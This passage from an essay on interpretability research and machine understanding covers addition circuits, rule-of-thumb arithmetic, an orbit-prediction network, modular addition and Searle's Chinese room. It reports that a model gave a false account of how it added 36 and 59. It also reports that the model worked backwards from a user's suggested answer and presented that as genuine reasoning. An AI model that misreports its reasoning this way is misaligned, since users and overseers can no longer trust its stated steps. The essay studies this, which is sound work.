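The same model answered 95 when asked for 36 + 59. Lindsey and colleagues found that it used several paths at once. One path estimated the answer at roughly 92, while another computed that numbers ending in 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5.

Neither path can give the exact answer alone, but together they can. Only one of the ten numbers from 88 to 97 ends in 5, so an estimate that is off by a few will still lead to 95. The researchers also found that the feature for sums of 6 and 9 was active outside arithmetic questions, such as when the model was predicting the year of a journal from its volume number.

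When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the one, and then added the tens, which is the method children learn at school. The researchers found no such procedure in the computation that produced the answer.

So the model gave one of the many explanations of carrying in its training text, rather than reporting what it had done. Asking a model how it reached an answer therefore isn't enough to find out. But the false explanation doesn't show that the model fails to understand addition, because adding and describing how you added are different abilities.

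People also give wrong accounts of their own thinking. In a study the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported in 1977, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to choose the pair on the far right. They gave reasons such as the quality of the knit, and nearly all denied that the position had affected their choice. People are usually better at describing how they did a sum, though, because they went through the steps consciously.

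Anthropic also asks whether the reasoning a model writes out before it answers represents the steps it actually takes. It can, because whatever the model writes becomes part of its input. If it writes "carry the one", it can use that note when it adds the tens. But Lindsey and colleagues gave the model a calculation involving a cosine it couldn't work out, and told it that the user had got 4. The model worked backwards from 4 to choose a value for the cosine, then presented this as a step towards the answer.

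In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues published work on verbalizable representations, internal states that a model can put into words. These need separate study because a model can use a state without reporting it. In the addition example, the estimate of 92 affected the answer but didn't appear in the model's explanation. A state that a model could both use and describe would be closer to what Ned Block calls access consciousness, though it wouldn't show that the model had any experiences.

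### Rules of thumb, and orbits without gravity

Combining an exact rule for the last digit with a rough estimate of the size is a reasonable method, but other researchers have found something messier. In "Arithmetic Without Algorithms", Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues found that several language models do arithmetic with a large collection of narrow rules of thumb. One neuron, for example, responds when the answer to a subtraction is between about 150 and 180, and makes the model more likely to answer with a number in that range. Each rule is too crude to give the answer by itself, but when many apply at once, the right answer usually gets the most support.

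This is evidence against the models having one general method of addition. It doesn't show that they merely memorised sums, since the rules also work for sums that weren't in the training data. But someone who understands addition can add numbers of any length, given enough time and paper, while there is no reason to expect a model with a rule for each range of numbers to be equally good at every range.

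Keyon Vafa, who had criticised an AI's incoherent map of Manhattan, found a more striking case. In the 2025 paper "What Has a Foundation Model Found?", he and three colleagues trained a network to predict the paths of planets in simulated solar systems. It predicted them very accurately. They wanted to know whether it had also learned Newton's law of gravitation, which says that the force between two bodies depends on their masses and the distance between them:

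*F* = *Gm*₁*m*₂ / *r*²

The researchers gave the network a little more training, this time to output the force on a planet. If it had already organised its information around masses, distances and forces, a few examples should have been enough for it to get the rest right. Its predictions were poor. The researchers then used software to find a formula that fitted the predictions, but the formula was nonsense and changed with the sample of solar systems.

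Kepler described the planets' orbits decades before Newton explained them, and it would be harsh to say he understood nothing about them. The network's training also rewarded it only for predicting positions, which put little pressure on it to represent forces. But Kepler found a few simple laws that hold for every planet, and nobody has shown that the network learned anything comparable. Someone who saw only its predictions would have had a much better impression of what it had learned.

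Vafa and his colleagues ran a similar test on Othello networks. When they trained a network further to output the whole board, it sometimes got discs wrong in ways that left the legal moves unchanged. This suggests that the network tracks the board mainly in the detail needed to choose a move. The earlier interventions are consistent with this, because they counted as successful if the network predicted the right moves.

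### Three tiers of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz offer a way to describe these results without having to say that a model either understands or doesn't. They start from the idea that understanding is a matter of seeing connections, and distinguish three tiers:

- *Conceptual understanding* connects different descriptions of one thing. Researchers at Anthropic found a feature in an earlier Claude model that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. When they turned it up to ten times its usual maximum and asked about the model's physical form, the model said that it was the bridge.
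- *State-of-the-world understanding* connects concepts into facts, such as the fact that the bridge is in San Francisco, and keeps track of changes.
- *Principled understanding* replaces a collection of separate facts with a rule that covers them all.

Another of Nanda's experiments gives the clearest example of the top tier. His team trained a small network on addition that wraps around at 113, as hours wrap around at 12 on a clock. In this arithmetic 55 + 71 is 13, because 126 is 13 more than 113. The network soon memorised the sums in its training data but did badly on sums it had not seen. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it began to get nearly all of those right too.

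The researchers worked out what had changed. The network had learned to treat each number as a position on a circle with 113 steps, so that adding two numbers meant adding two angles. It did this with a formula from school trigonometry:

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

It then scored each possible answer *c* by how close it was to *a* + *b* on the circle, using cos(2π(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113). The right answer scores 1, but an answer that is one too high scores 0.998. The network therefore also used circles with bigger steps between consecutive numbers. With steps 41 times as big, the answer that is one too high scores −0.65. The network added the scores from five circles, and only the right answer scored high on all of them.

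A penalty on large weights had pushed the network towards this compact method, and it had nothing else to learn. Beckmann and Queloz put it in the top tier and the Othello network in the middle one. The other results can be placed in a similar way, with reservations:

| Result | Tier it supports | Main reservation |
|---|---|---|
| Dallas and Austin | Conceptual, for Texas, and state-of-the-world, for its capital | A memorised link probably helped |
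| Othello | State-of-the-world, updated after each move | Rules of thumb also affect the moves |
| Karel | State-of-the-world, for the robot's position | No test of whether the network uses it |
| Addition that wraps around at 113 | Principled | The network was trained on nothing else |
| 36 + 59 | Partly principled, for the last digit | Other narrow rules and estimates do the rest |
| Planetary orbits | No evidence for the principled tier | The test asked about forces, which the original training didn't reward |

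Beckmann and Queloz describe the inside of a large model as a "motley mix" of mechanisms, which often work on the same question at once. Memorised text, shortcuts and general methods all contribute to the answer, and a worse method can outweigh a better one. For example, researchers found a mechanism in one model that correctly recognises valid arguments, but the model was still less likely to accept a valid argument with absurd premises. People make this mistake too, although they can learn to set the absurdity aside.

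Researchers can sometimes separate a model's mechanisms for recall from its mechanisms for reasoning. Jack Merullo and colleagues removed the weights that mattered for only a few inputs. The model became much worse at reciting text and answering factual questions from memory, but its logical reasoning was largely unharmed. So it is more useful to ask whether a model understood a particular question than whether it understands in general.

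### What could internal evidence settle?

Someone who thinks that understanding consists in having the right internal representations and using them should take these experiments seriously. The results could have been different: replacing Texas with California could have left the answer unchanged, and the orbit network could have turned out to contain Newton's law. The experiments can settle whether a particular answer depended on a particular representation, which no conversation with the model could do. They can't yet settle whether a model understands a whole subject, partly because there is no agreement on how many connections that requires.

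If someone thinks understanding is an ability, looking inside a model gives them less direct evidence of it. It can still help predict where the ability will fail, since a collection of narrow rules is likely to have gaps. Someone who thinks understanding requires experience would also need a theory of which internal states are conscious.

Searle could accept all of these findings and still deny that the model understands anything. Suppose the man in the room works through the model's calculations for the Dallas question by hand. Someone tells him to replace one list of numbers with another, and his answer changes from Austin to Sacramento. He doesn't know that he has swapped Texas for California. To Searle, the "Texas feature" is more syntax, and only the researchers know what it stands for.

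The Othello network lends some support to this objection. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* says that connecting the network to the game takes "bridge principles", including the convention that assigns each token to a square. People supplied that convention, and the same internal states would fit 64 lamps that switched one another on and off according to the same rules. One reply is that the network's states are about Othello because it learned from Othello games, but this depends on a theory of grounding, not on the probe results.

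Nothing researchers find inside a program seems able to test Searle's claim that running a program isn't enough for understanding. He would call whatever they found formal structure, which he has already argued is insufficient. That isn't necessarily a fault in his claim, since no survey could disprove that bachelors are unmarried either. But a claim that observation can't test depends entirely on the argument for it, and the Chinese room leaves open whether something other than the man understands.

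Searle allows evidence about whether a machine understands, but he treats evidence for and against differently. He said he would stop crediting a robot with thoughts if he learned that a formal program accounted for its behaviour, so what we find inside a machine can count against understanding. For it to count in favour, someone would have to discover which causal powers of the brain produce understanding and then find them in the machine.

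Neuroscientists looking for those powers would have to use much the same methods. They would record which cells respond when someone thinks of Texas, stimulate those cells, and see whether her answers change. Searle would take the results as part of an explanation of how she understands, because he already believes that brains understand, but he would take the same results from a computer as more syntax. He has a reason for the difference, since each of us knows from our own case that a brain can understand. Still, his conclusion would come from what he assumed at the start rather than from the experiments.

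A better test of Searle's view would compare one person's brain in two conditions, such as hearing a Chinese sentence before and after she learns the language. If the difference depended on a chemical process that computers lack, Searle would have the kind of evidence he lacked in 1980. If it were a change in how her brain cells affect one another, which a program could copy, he could still say that this pattern produces understanding only in living cells, but he would have to explain what the cells add.
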